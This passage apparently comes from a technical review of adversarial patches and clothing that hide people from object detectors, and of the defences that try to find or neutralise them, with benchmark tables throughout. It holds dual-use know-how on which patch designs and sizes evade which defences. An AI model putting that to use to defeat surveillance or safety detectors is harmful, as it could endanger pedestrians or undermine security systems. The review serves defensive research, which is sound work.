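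Some of the strongest attacks in 2026 were still weak on natural appearance. The pedestrian attack with the copied table lowered mAP to between 0.89 and 28.40 on the eight detectors, but its paper lists the patch's naturalness as a limitation. Its appearance penalty favours smoothness, medium brightness and some variation in colour, all of which a patch can have without resembling anything. *AdvTiles* says that combining natural appearance with attack strength is still challenging, although it credits another 2026 method, based on a diffusion model, with improving both.

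AdvTiles reports an average success rate of 86.2 per cent with a camouflage print, while the conventional patch of Thys and colleagues succeeded only 12.6 per cent of the time in its digital tests. Most of the difference probably comes from area, because the camouflage covers a T-shirt and trousers and the patch covers only part of the chest. But the larger area is possible partly because the print looks natural. An attacker can wear a whole outfit of camouflage without attracting much attention, which would be hard in the colours of a conventional patch. A naturalistic pattern that is weaker per square centimetre can therefore be the stronger attack if it covers more of the clothing.

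## Defences that look for patches

A naturalistic patch is usually weaker than a conventional one, but it may do more damage to a defended system if the defence fails to find it. Most patch defences score each part of the incoming picture for signs of a patch, mark the suspicious pixels on a mask, and black out, smooth or repaint them before passing the picture to the vision model. They differ mainly in which signs they look for, and a natural look removes only some of those signs.

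### What counts as a sign of a patch

Local gradients smoothing (LGS) detects sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Zheng and colleagues explain that it relies on patches varying more intensely than clean images, and that it smooths the regions where the texture changes most. A plain shirt might contain a row of pixels with values of 120, 124, 129 and 133, which changes by 4 or 5 at each step. A conventional patch can contain many rows with values like 10, 240, 30 and 220, which change by about 200 at each step. A generated dog has large changes along its outline and few elsewhere, so LGS detects much less.

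Jedi looks for high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values in a small window are:

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the share of pixels with value v. A window of one colour has an entropy of 0 bits, one with four equally common values has 2 bits, and one with 64 has 6 bits. According to Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, Jedi keeps the dense high-entropy areas of a picture, and a small network completes them into a mask. Entropy ignores how the values are arranged, so smooth shading can score as high as speckle made from the same values. A naturalistic patch can therefore have high entropy, but so can leaves, gravel and printed fabric, which makes the patch harder to single out.

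Jedi also depends on a threshold for what counts as high entropy. Byrd Victorica and colleagues put one, two or four patches on 3,334 ImageNet photographs and counted the high-entropy regions at different thresholds. The count separated patched photographs from clean ones at some thresholds but not others.

Three other defences learn from examples. Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, then completes the marked shape. Ad-YOLO trains a detector to find patches, alternating between improving the patch and improving the detector. NAPGuard, designed with naturalistic patches in mind, is a modified YOLOv5 that detects only one class, "patch". Its training loss steers it towards the fine detail that makes the attack work, and a filter suppresses natural features at run time. The published dataset that accompanies it, GAP, contains 25 types of patch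 in 9,266 images. All three defences can miss a patch that looks unlike their training examples. For example, a network trained only on patches of coloured noise is unlikely to mark one that looks like a dog.

PAD needs no examples of patches. It slides a window over the picture and maps two signs of a patch: how little each part has to do with its surroundings, and how much it differs from them in image quality. It then uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects, to turn the suspicious areas into masks. Most naturalistic patches still show the first sign, since a dog's face on someone's chest has little to do with the rest of the scene, but a patch that copied its surroundings would not.

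DIFFender and NutNet use generative models that have learned what ordinary pictures look like, and treat the parts of a photograph that fit the model badly as a patch. DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model to locate the patch and repaint it. Patches made with a generative model should be especially good at defeating this approach, since they should fit a similar model well. But the defence models the whole photograph, and a dog's face in the middle of a torso may still fit badly.

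### One defence against three patches

Lin and colleagues tested SAC on YOLOv2 in *Diffusion to Confusion*. The table gives mAP, with clean photographs scoring 100.

| Patch | No defence | With SAC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, Thys and colleagues | 2.68 | 24.53 | 21.85 |
| GAN | 12.06 | 16.32 | 4.26 |
| Diffusion | 11.62 | 11.62 | 0.00 |

SAC did nothing against the diffusion patch. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because its designers had trained it on noise patches. The conventional patch was the strongest of the three without SAC and the weakest with it, but even then it cut the detector's score to a quarter of normal. These results come from testing one defence on one old detector.

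### Eleven defences against thirteen attacks

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues covers 11 defences, two of which are certified, meaning that they come with a mathematical guarantee under stated conditions. The team made 94 patches by running 13 attacks on 11 detectors, with full access to each detector. They then made 94,000 images by pasting the patches into photographs from INRIA and COCO in a standardised way.

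Averaged over the 11 detectors, AP for people was 30.74 with no defence. It rose to 76.53 with NutNet, 76.12 with PAD, 75.94 with NAPGuard and 71.58 with LGS. The weakest defences, DIFFender and Z-Mask, raised it to about 56. NutNet was also the most dependable, as its lowest score was 55.79, compared with 40.99 for PAD and 11.98 for DIFFender. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

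The results differ greatly between patches, which these averages don't show. Zheng and colleagues compared six of the defences on individual attacks, including the three that Lin and colleagues had used. Each cell gives the AP after the defence, with the gain in brackets.

| Defence | Conventional patch | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.89 | 73.48 | 71.23 |
| SAC | 52.37 (+18.48) | 73.47 (−0.01) | 71.42 (+0.19) |
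| Ad-YOLO | 57.34 (+23.45) | 75.48 (+2.00) | 72.16 (+0.93) |
| NAPGuard | 74.36 (+40.47) | 81.26 (+7.78) | 74.01 (+2.78) |
| PAD | 68.36 (+34.47) | 83.15 (+9.67) | 84.59 (+13.36) |
| DIFFender | 51.59 (+17.70) | 67.51 (−5.97) | 72.08 (+0.85) |
| NutNet | 72.32 (+38.43) | 80.50 (+7.02) | 81.32 (+10.09) |

Every defence helped the detector far less against the naturalistic patches, and DIFFender made the detector worse under the GAN patch. Zheng and colleagues conclude that naturalistic patches evade defences better.

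The benchmark also measures how much each mask overlaps the patch, with overlap defined as for detection boxes. SAC's mask overlapped the conventional patch by 20.92 per cent and the GAN patch by 0.07 per cent, so it almost entirely missed the GAN patch.

NutNet, by contrast, located the GAN patch more accurately than the conventional one, with masks that overlapped them by 38.86 and 20.80 per cent respectively. Yet it gained only 7 points against the GAN patch, compared with 38 against the conventional one, because the GAN patch had done much less damage.

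A fairer measure is the share of the lost score that a defence restores, which requires the detector's score on clean photographs. If that score is 90, the conventional patch lowers it by 56.1 points, the GAN patch by 16.5 and the diffusion patch by 18.8. On that assumption, PAD restores 61 per cent of the points lost to the conventional patch, 59 per cent for the GAN patch and 71 per cent for the diffusion patch, so it works about as well against naturalistic patches as against conventional ones. In the same order, NutNet restores 68, 42 and 54 per cent, and SAC restores 33, 0 and 1 per cent. If the clean score were 100, PAD's shares would be 52, 36 and 46 per cent, so the comparison depends on the assumed clean score. Under either assumption, SAC and Ad-YOLO largely miss naturalistic patches, while PAD and NutNet do not.

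### Evading a defence and doing more harm

An attacker who expects a defence should care about the AP after the defence has run, and the conventional patch usually left it lower than the naturalistic patches did. With NutNet, the detector's AP was 72.32 under the conventional patch and 80.50 under the GAN patch. The conventional patch was the stronger attack in 11 of the 12 pairings of a defence with a naturalistic patch. The exception was NAPGuard against the diffusion patch, where the two were nearly tied, at 74.36 for the conventional patch and 74.01 for the diffusion patch.

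Let U be the AP without a defence and G the gain from the defence, with subscripts n for the naturalistic patch and c for the conventional one. The naturalistic patch does more harm to the defended system only if

Uₙ − U꜀ < G꜀ − Gₙ

The left side is the strength the patch loses by looking natural, and the right side is the strength it gains by evading the defence. In the test by Lin and colleagues, the diffusion patch lost 8.94 points and gained 21.85, so it was the stronger attack once SAC was in place. In the benchmark, it lost 37.34 points and gained only 18.29 against SAC.

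SAC had similar effects in the two studies. It raised scores by 21.85 and 18.48 points against the conventional patch, and by 0.00 and 0.19 against the diffusion patch. The studies differ in how much harm the patches did before any defence. The diffusion patch left YOLOv2 with a score of 11.62 in one study and the detectors in the other with 71.23.

Several differences could contribute to this gap. Lin and colleagues tested patches on the one detector they were made for, which patches fool easily, and scored it against its own output on clean images. Zheng and colleagues placed all the patches the same way, which may not be the best placement for each attack. If this made the naturalistic patches smaller, that alone could weaken them a great deal, since the GAN patch loses most of its strength at half its normal size. The conventional patch was also much weaker in the benchmark than in the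 SAC test, so the benchmark's conditions were probably harder for every attack.

In the benchmark, AP under the naturalistic patches is 71 to 73, about what an ordinary picture of the same size might produce. The defences' small gains may therefore be partly due to weak reproductions of the attacks. Stronger naturalistic patches would do more damage and so better test whether a defence can repair it.

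Even when a defence finds a patch, the detector can still miss the person. NAPGuard located patches more accurately than any other defence in the benchmark, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which had only average accuracy. Larger patches were easier to find, yet the detector still did worse with them, probably because blacking them out hides more of the person. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by the detector's AP for people rather than by how accurately the defence locates patches.

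### Fine detail or unfamiliarity

The NAPGuard paper uses image frequency to explain why naturalistic patches are hard to detect. Broad shapes and gradual shading are the low frequencies of an image, and fine texture and sharp edges are the high ones. According to the paper, a patch's adversarial effect is mainly in the high frequencies. In a naturalistic patch, this fine detail looks more like its surroundings, so a defence has trouble separating the two. Shao's finding that a slight blur greatly weakens a patch fits the claim that the attack depends on fine detail.

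Zheng and colleagues reject the explanation that defences are less effective against naturalistic patches because these contain less high-frequency detail. They plotted the frequency content of five patches and found little difference in the high frequencies between the naturalistic and conventional ones. They argue that the cause is instead that naturalistic patches come from a different distribution of images than the patches defences have learned to recognise.

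The frequency plots are weak evidence against the claim by NAPGuard's designers that the fine detail in a naturalistic patch resembles its surroundings. The plots show how much fine detail a patch has, but not how it is arranged. Fur and random speckle could have the same amount of high-frequency content, and a network could still respond to them quite differently. The designers' claim does not require a naturalistic patch to have less fine detail.

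The evidence for the distribution explanation is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard way of comparing two sets of images. A program runs every image through a trained classifier and records 2,048 numbers for each. It then computes

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average numbers for the two sets, C₁ and C₂ describe how the numbers vary together within each set, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. In the benchmark, the three conventional attacks were close to one another by this measure and the two naturalistic attacks were farther away.

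FID normally compares two sets of thousands of images. If each set contains only one patch, there is no variation within it, so C₁ and C₂ are zero and the formula reduces to the squared distance between two pictures. A different dog could give a very different result. The benchmark has about seven patches per attack on average, and seven images can vary in at most six directions out of 2,048. Pasting the patches into many photographs would make the sets larger, but their differences would still come from the same few patches.

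The distances cover only two naturalistic attacks and three conventional ones, so they show at most that these particular pictures differ, which a reader can already see. They can't show that this difference is why the defences fail. The paper also describes the calculation in two ways, as a comparison of patches with clean images and as a comparison of patches with one another.

The gains in the benchmark support the distribution explanation better than the distances do. SAC and Ad-YOLO learn from example patches and gained almost nothing against naturalistic ones, while PAD, which does not rely on examples, gained the most. NAPGuard fits the explanation less well, because it also learns from examples but gained nearly 8 points against the GAN patch.

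The two explanations are also compatible, because the distribution of a set of images includes their fine detail. A defence could fail because it has not learned the kind of fine detail that naturalistic patches contain.

### What retraining adds

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on naturalistic patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on 60 per cent of their images and tested them on the rest. They also tested the defences on patches from Wu and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues, which they had left out of the training. The table gives AP before and after retraining.

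| Patch | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, Thys and colleagues | 56.53, then 73.29 | 65.54, then 72.07 | 78.45, then 85.10 |
| GAN | 70.03, then 76.86 | 72.94, then 78.52 | 78.96, then 85.42 |
| Diffusion | 68.50, then 76.48 | 69.26, then 76.83 | 71.37, then 85.71 |
| Wu and colleagues (left out) | 4.17, then 71.29 | 18.29, then 22.36 | 52.21, then 73.16 |
| Xu and colleagues (left out) | 34.27, then 64.47 | 8.19, then 37.53 | 50.21, then 70.89 |

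The paper's average gain of 15.09 points combines these results with those for two more conventional attacks, for a total of 21 pairings of defence and attack. One pairing, SAC against the patch of Wu and colleagues, gained 67 points. The six pairings with a naturalistic patch gained 8.1 points on average. The largest of these six gains, NAPGuard's 14 points against the diffusion patch, is the best sign that retraining can make up for a patch's natural look.

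However, the retrained defences had probably been trained on the same naturalistic patches used in the test. The 94,000 images amount to 1,000 per patch, and the training part has 56,400, which is 600 per patch but not a multiple of 1,000. The split therefore seems to divide each patch's images between training and test, so the same dog patch appears on some people in training and on others in the test. The two patches left out of training were both conventional. The experiment did not test any defence on naturalistic patches missing from its training data, which an attacker would make with a new prompt.

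Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained programs to detect patches in photographs, using ten published patches and 4,000 clean photographs. When a program was tested on new photographs containing the patch it had trained on, the best version was right about 99 per cent of the time. When a program trained on one patch was tested on the other nine, the best version averaged 79.9 per cent on COCO and 76.9 per cent on ImageNet. The versions that did best on familiar patches also lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

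Kumar and Agarwal's accuracy on COCO also varied with the training patch, from 73 to 86 per cent. They warn that high accuracy on familiar patches gives a false sense of security. But each of their programs learned from a single patch. The large gains against the conventional patches left out of retraining suggest that a defence trained on dozens of patches should generalise better.

### NAPGuard in other tests

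Hu and colleagues' tests of DynamicPAE provide weaker evidence that naturalistic patches escape NAPGuard. The researchers placed patches in COCO photographs and measured NAPGuard's AP in detecting the patches themselves, so a higher number is better for the defender. A higher λ makes DynamicPAE's patches stronger but more visible.

| Patch | Found by NAPGuard (made for YOLOv5s) | Found by NAPGuard (made for YOLOv8n) |
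|---|---|---|
| GAN | 65.97 | 97.69 |
| T-SEA (conventional) | 70.99 | 97.87 |
| DynamicPAE, λ = 0.5 | 67.09 | 20.24 |
| DynamicPAE, λ = 1 | 83.07 | 66.09 |

NAPGuard found the GAN patch almost as often as the conventional one. The choice of target detector made a much larger difference, changing the result for the GAN patch by over 30 points. But in the benchmark, NAPGuard's masks overlapped the T-SEA patch by 77 per cent and the GAN patch by only 11 per cent. The two tests measure detection differently, and one set of GAN patches may be much easier to find than another.

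DynamicPAE's patches for YOLOv8n at λ = 0.5 were about as strong as T-SEA, leaving AP for people at 58.75 against 60.43, but NAPGuard rarely found them. These patches resemble the particular clothing they cover, so fitting the background seems to have helped more against NAPGuard than showing a realistic picture did. (For YOLOv5s at λ = 1, the paper's text gives a detection rate of 95.34, which does not match its table.)

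NAPGuard can also fail against conventional patches. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a patch without regard to appearance and pasted it into INRIA photographs, which average about 630 by 650 pixels, and into driving photographs up to 1,920 pixels wide. For PAD, they measured the share of photographs in which at least one person had no detection box touching them.

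| | INRIA | KITTI | BDD100K | nuImages | A2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by NAPGuard (AP) | 99.46 | 58.15 | 50.91 | 42.92 | 49.73 |
| Attack success without PAD (%) | 23.25 | 38.37 | 60.04 | 54.44 | 43.12 |
| Attack success with PAD (%) | 18.02 | 50.68 | 57.32 | 48.05 | 48.40 |

NAPGuard was almost perfect on INRIA but lost about half of its AP on the driving photographs, where people and their patches take up less of the picture. It drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch. PAD had little effect overall and worsened results on two of the four driving sets, partly because it mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. Cao and colleagues attribute these failures to the small size of the patches and note that both defences were trained on INRIA.

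Given this result, a patch defence that does well on the benchmark, where all the images were 416 by 416 pixels, may fail on a car's camera for reasons unrelated to how natural the patch looks. Zheng and colleagues also ran a smaller physical test, with 30 types of printed patch photographed from up to nine metres away. LGS and NAPGuard removed the printed patch in the paper's example, but PAD did worse than in the digital tests because it tended to mistake people for patches.

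### Patches that blend in completely

Dutta and Zhang's invisible patch starts from the pixels already in the photograph, so it lacks most of the signs that defences look for. They tested it against six defences on the classifier ResNet-50. The table gives the share of photographs that the classifier still labelled "toaster" after each defence had run. The middle row is for a patch whose pixels may each differ from the original photograph by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

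| Patch | Jedi | Jujutsu | SAC | DW | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, Brown and colleagues | 46.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| Limited to a change of 16 | 68.2 | 95.1 | 11.6 | 79.0 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| Invisible | 78.6 | 99.8 | 100 | 89.8 | 99.8 | 98.6 |

Jujutsu and DW look for the part of a picture that most influences the classifier, on the assumption that a patch dominates its attention. But in about 70 per cent of the invisible patch's images, the point of greatest attention was outside the patch. DiffPAD, like DIFFender, uses a diffusion model to clean the picture. Jedi did best against the invisible patch but still let through nearly four in five. The attack tends to hide its changes in busy texture, which has high entropy, and this may be why Jedi caught some of them.

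Unlike a dog patch on a T-shirt, the invisible patch works in only one photograph and attacks a classifier, whereas SAC was designed to protect object detectors. Dutta and Zhang also made every patch before applying the defences, so they did not test adaptive attacks.

The middle row shows that a patch can get past several defences even when people notice it. Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people with a background in machine learning pairs of clean and altered photographs and asked which was altered. The participants picked out the patch with the limit of 16 in 94.5 per cent of cases and the invisible patch in 4.2 per cent. The patch with the limit of 16 still got past Jujutsu, DIFFender and DiffPAD more than 90 per cent of the time.

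## Defences that do not depend on how a patch looks

Some defences work without checking whether part of an image looks like a patch. They blank out every place where a patch could be, monitor the vision model's internal activations, or redraw the whole image. Blanking out comes with a proof that the patch's appearance makes no difference. The other two have no such proof, so only tests on naturalistic patches can show whether appearance affects them.

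### Covering every place a patch could be

A patch can't affect a classifier if a mask hides it, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), designed for any image classifier, therefore uses a set of masks placed so that at least one completely hides a patch of an assumed size, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

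For example, suppose a picture is 6 by 6 pixels and a patch is 2 by 2. If masks 3 pixels wide start at pixels 0, 2 and 3, at least one of them fully covers the patch at any horizontal position. Using the same three positions vertically gives a grid of nine masks. Suppose the picture shows a dog, and a patch in the top left corner makes the classifier label it a cat.

1. The program classifies the picture nine times, once under each mask. The top left mask hides the patch, so the answer is "dog". The other eight leave it visible and give seven answers of "cat" and one of "fox".
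2. The answers disagree, so the program checks the two masks that went against the majority by adding each of the nine masks as a second one.
3. With the "fox" mask in place, adding the top left mask hides the patch and the answer changes to "dog". The program rejects "fox".
4. With the "dog" mask in place, the patch is already hidden. Every second mask gives "dog", so the program returns "dog".

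If no minority answer passes this check, the program returns the majority answer.

The guarantee holds if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, which here means 45 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. If all the first-round answers agree, they must be right, because one of the masks hides the patch. A wrong minority answer always fails the second-round check, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch gives a right minority answer, which passes the check and is returned instead. The guarantee does not depend on what the patch shows or what the attacker knows.

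On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 per cent of clean photographs correctly. For 62.1 per cent of photographs, it guaranteed the right label against any square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. The others may also resist such patches, but this is not proven. The 2 per cent size is a serious limit for naturalistic patches, which often need a large area to work. The guarantee does not apply to the flowers of Doan and colleagues, which cover 10 to 20 per cent of the picture, but it does apply to Dutta and Zhang's invisible patch at its smallest size, 2 per cent.

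Larger masks also hide more of the object. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels on 32 by 32 images to protect against a 5 by 5 patch. PatchCleanser can guarantee the label of a sign only if the network classifies it correctly under all 666 pairs of masks. With ordinary training, this was true of only 1.7 per cent of signs for a small network and 4.8 per cent for ResNet-50, because one mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. Training the networks on signs covered by the same pairs of masks raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, and lowered accuracy on clean signs by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

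*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two-mask method to classifiers that give a picture several labels. For object detectors, *ObjectSeeker* (2022) draws lines across the picture, blanks out each side of each line in turn, and runs the detector on the rest. With 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, this takes 120 extra runs. If someone wears a patch on the chest, some of these masks hide the patch and leave an arm or the head visible. The defence can guarantee finding that person only if the detector recognises a person from what is left. *ObjectSeeker* needs no estimate of the patch's size.

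This protection reduces accuracy. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, ObjectSeeker raised AP under one conventional patch from 32.20 to 69.16 on YOLOv3 and from 43.67 to 71.45 on Faster R-CNN. DetectorGuard, the other certified defence, was less than a point behind, while NutNet and PAD, which offer no guarantee, reached 85 to 87. But the attack was not designed to evade any of the defences, which favours those without a guarantee.

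In a test in *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025), ObjectSeeker lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on the GAN patch from 71.3 to 27.4. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to ObjectSeeker's assumption that each picture contains one patch, whereas everyone in their photographs wore one. That may not fully explain it. ObjectSeeker keeps the boxes that the detector finds in the unmasked picture, so it should not miss many more people than the detector alone, yet recall fell from 62.9 to 21.2. A strict confidence threshold could have contributed. The test is therefore weak evidence of how ObjectSeeker handles a single naturalistic patch.

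### Guarantees for pictures that may already have a patch

PatchCleanser's proof starts from a clean picture with a known label. Pictures from a camera in use are unlabelled and may already contain a patch. Repeating the check on such a picture doesn't help. If the patch has changed the classifier's answer, the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, so the answers under different masks disagree and the check fails.

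One alternative is to guarantee only an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of guarantee to pictures the classifier already gets wrong. But Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose to stop the system from answering.

The same team's newer method, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), can guarantee a label for a patched picture. It applies up to four masks at once, which allows for a second patch in addition to one that may already be there. The team tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs to which they had added a patch. Where the patch had changed the classifier's answer, MRCert returned the right label with a guarantee in 35.1 per cent of cases for patches 16 pixels wide (0.5 per cent of the picture) and 24.8 per cent for patches 32 pixels wide.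 *PatchCURE* (2023), a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser, scored zero at both sizes.

MRCert gives its guarantee for fewer clean photographs than PatchCURE, 39.5 per cent against 53.4 for 32-pixel patches. Checking the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. The certified methods for classifiers don't need testing on naturalistic patches because their proofs cover any patch content, but patch size remains an open problem.

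### Monitoring the model's activations

A patch has to outweigh the rest of the picture, so it often produces unusually large activations, the values computed inside the network. A defence can look for these large values instead of judging the patch's appearance directly. However, a naturalistic patch may have a weaker effect and so be harder to detect.

Z-mask compares a picture's activations in the network's early and late layers with those for clean pictures, and masks the areas where the activations are too high. In the benchmark, it was among the weakest defences on average. Its lowest score on any detector was 6.43, and it took about 0.4 seconds per picture. The main comparison of individual attacks leaves out Z-mask, so it has no separate result for Z-mask against naturalistic patches.

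SpaNN, by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, sums the activations of the defended network's first layer into a single map. For each of 20 thresholds, from zero to 95 per cent of the map's maximum, it marks the positions above the threshold and groups neighbouring marks into clusters. A patch changes how the number and spread of the clusters vary with the threshold, and a small network learns to recognise this change. SpaNN only detects patches and doesn't repair the image.

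SpaNN's designers trained it on a conventional patch and tested it on a diffusion patch made with the method of Lin and colleagues. On the photographs in which the patch hid someone, together with their clean versions, SpaNN was right 90.15 per cent of the time. Themis, another activation-based defence, scored 87.88 per cent, Jedi 68.94 and NAPGuard 65.91. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a patch that looks natural. But the sample was small, because the patch hid someone in only 66 of the 288 test photographs (22.9 per cent), compared with 80.9 per cent for a conventional patch. SpaNN's lead over Themis was three pictures out of 132. When the patch failed to hide anyone, SpaNN's accuracy was about the same, at 92.12 per cent.

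### Redrawing the whole picture

DisPatch, the method of Ma and colleagues, redraws the picture with a diffusion model that fills in missing areas. The program divides the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 cells, alternately black and white like a chessboard. The model redraws all the black cells from the white ones, then all the white cells from the black ones, and the two results together make a complete new picture. The program compares this with the original, sorts the pixels into those that changed a lot and those that changed little, and replaces only the ones that changed a lot.

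The table gives mAP on INRIA, before and after the defence.

| Detector | Clean | Conventional patch | GAN patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.0 | 49.8, then 90.3 | 70.7, then 84.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.3 | 51.0, then 93.2 | 71.3, then 90.6 |
| DETR | 94.5 | 65.6, then 93.2 | 87.7, then 92.5 |

DisPatch was the best of the defences tested against the GAN patch on all three detectors, but the patch's appearance still made a difference. DisPatch restored 93 to 98 per cent of the points lost to the conventional patch but only 66 to 77 per cent of those lost to the GAN patch. Redrawing probably changes a generated dog's face less because the face already resembles what a generative model would produce. With the defence running, the GAN patch therefore did more harm than the conventional one, a result that was rare in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

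Ma and colleagues did not test a diffusion patch, which might survive redrawing even better, and the only printed patch they tested was a conventional one. The defence takes 0.32 seconds per picture on a fast graphics card, so they recommend it for reviewing recorded video rather than for driving.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Zheng and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of each defence. PAD was largely unaffected, while SAC and LGS were much easier to get past. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, although NutNet had the best average score against ordinary attacks. Z-mask and Jedi also held up fairly well, and Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch without the signs these defences look for is a weaker patch. They attribute PAD's resistance to its complex model, which makes the attack hard to optimise. This is weaker protection than a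 proof of robustness, because another search method might find a patch that works.

Ma and colleagues tested patches designed to evade DisPatch on YOLOv3. With the defence running, mAP stayed at 90.4 or above for the conventional patch and 84.5 or above for the GAN patch, slightly higher than under the ordinary attack. Byrd Victorica and colleagues report that patches designed to avoid SpaNN lost their ability to hide people faster than SpaNN lost its ability to detect the patches. The designers of each defence ran these attacks themselves, and other teams might find stronger ones.

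### One set of clothes against nine defences

The most serious physical test of patch defences used clothes instead of a patch. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, researchers made two sets of clothes, each a shirt and trousers with one pattern, which they optimised by rendering a 3D model of a person. They designed one set against an undefended Faster R-CNN detector and the other jointly against three versions of it, two of which had defences. Two people wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN missed them under each defence, in per cent.

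| Defence | What it does | Undefended set | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training | Trains the detector on faint noise | 5.47 | 64.84 |
| IDBD | Masks areas with high entropy and sharp changes | 25.00 | 69.53 |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the picture | 72.66 | 81.25 |
| LGS | Smooths sharp changes | 28.12 | 82.81 |
| Jedi | Repaints areas with high entropy | 78.91 | 87.50 |
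| APE | Limits unusual activations in suspect areas | 92.19 | 94.53 |
| SAC | Segments patches it has learned to recognise | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches it has learned to recognise | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| FNC | Caps the size of activations | 95.31 | 98.44 |

Adversarial training and LGS mostly withstood the first set but failed against the second. SAC and NAPGuard did not change the success rate for either set, so they probably found little or nothing to remove. The study counts a detection only when the overlap is more than 0.5, so its figures may overstate the attack's success, as AdvTexture's probably do.

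The researchers used AdvCaT's rendering method but left out the step that produces its camouflage look, so their test does not cover naturalistic clothing. They also did not test PAD, NutNet, Z-mask, DisPatch or any certified defence.

Patch size matters even when a defence makes no assumption about it. The same researchers enlarged a patch to 1.5 times its usual width, or 2.25 times its area. FNC helped at the usual size, but at the larger size it made no clear difference against a patch designed with the defence in mind. FNC limits how large the activations can be at each position, but not how many positions the patch affects, so a larger patch can probably compensate for weaker activations by affecting more positions.

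Other defences rely more directly on a patch being small. Learned detectors look for a patch with an edge and ordinary clothing around it, and a printed outfit has neither. Masking works only if enough of the object stays visible to be recognised, but hiding a shirt and trousers leaves only a head, hands and feet. Redrawing fills each cell from its neighbours, which carry the same pattern on a printed outfit. On YOLOv3, DisPatch did worse against larger patches, although mAP was still above 60 at 1.5 times the usual patch width, compared with below 10 without a defence. When Ma and colleagues pasted squares of AdvTexture onto people, DisPatch raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 59.8 to 81.8, and PAD raised it to 88.8. This test does not measure how either defence would perform against a whole outfit.
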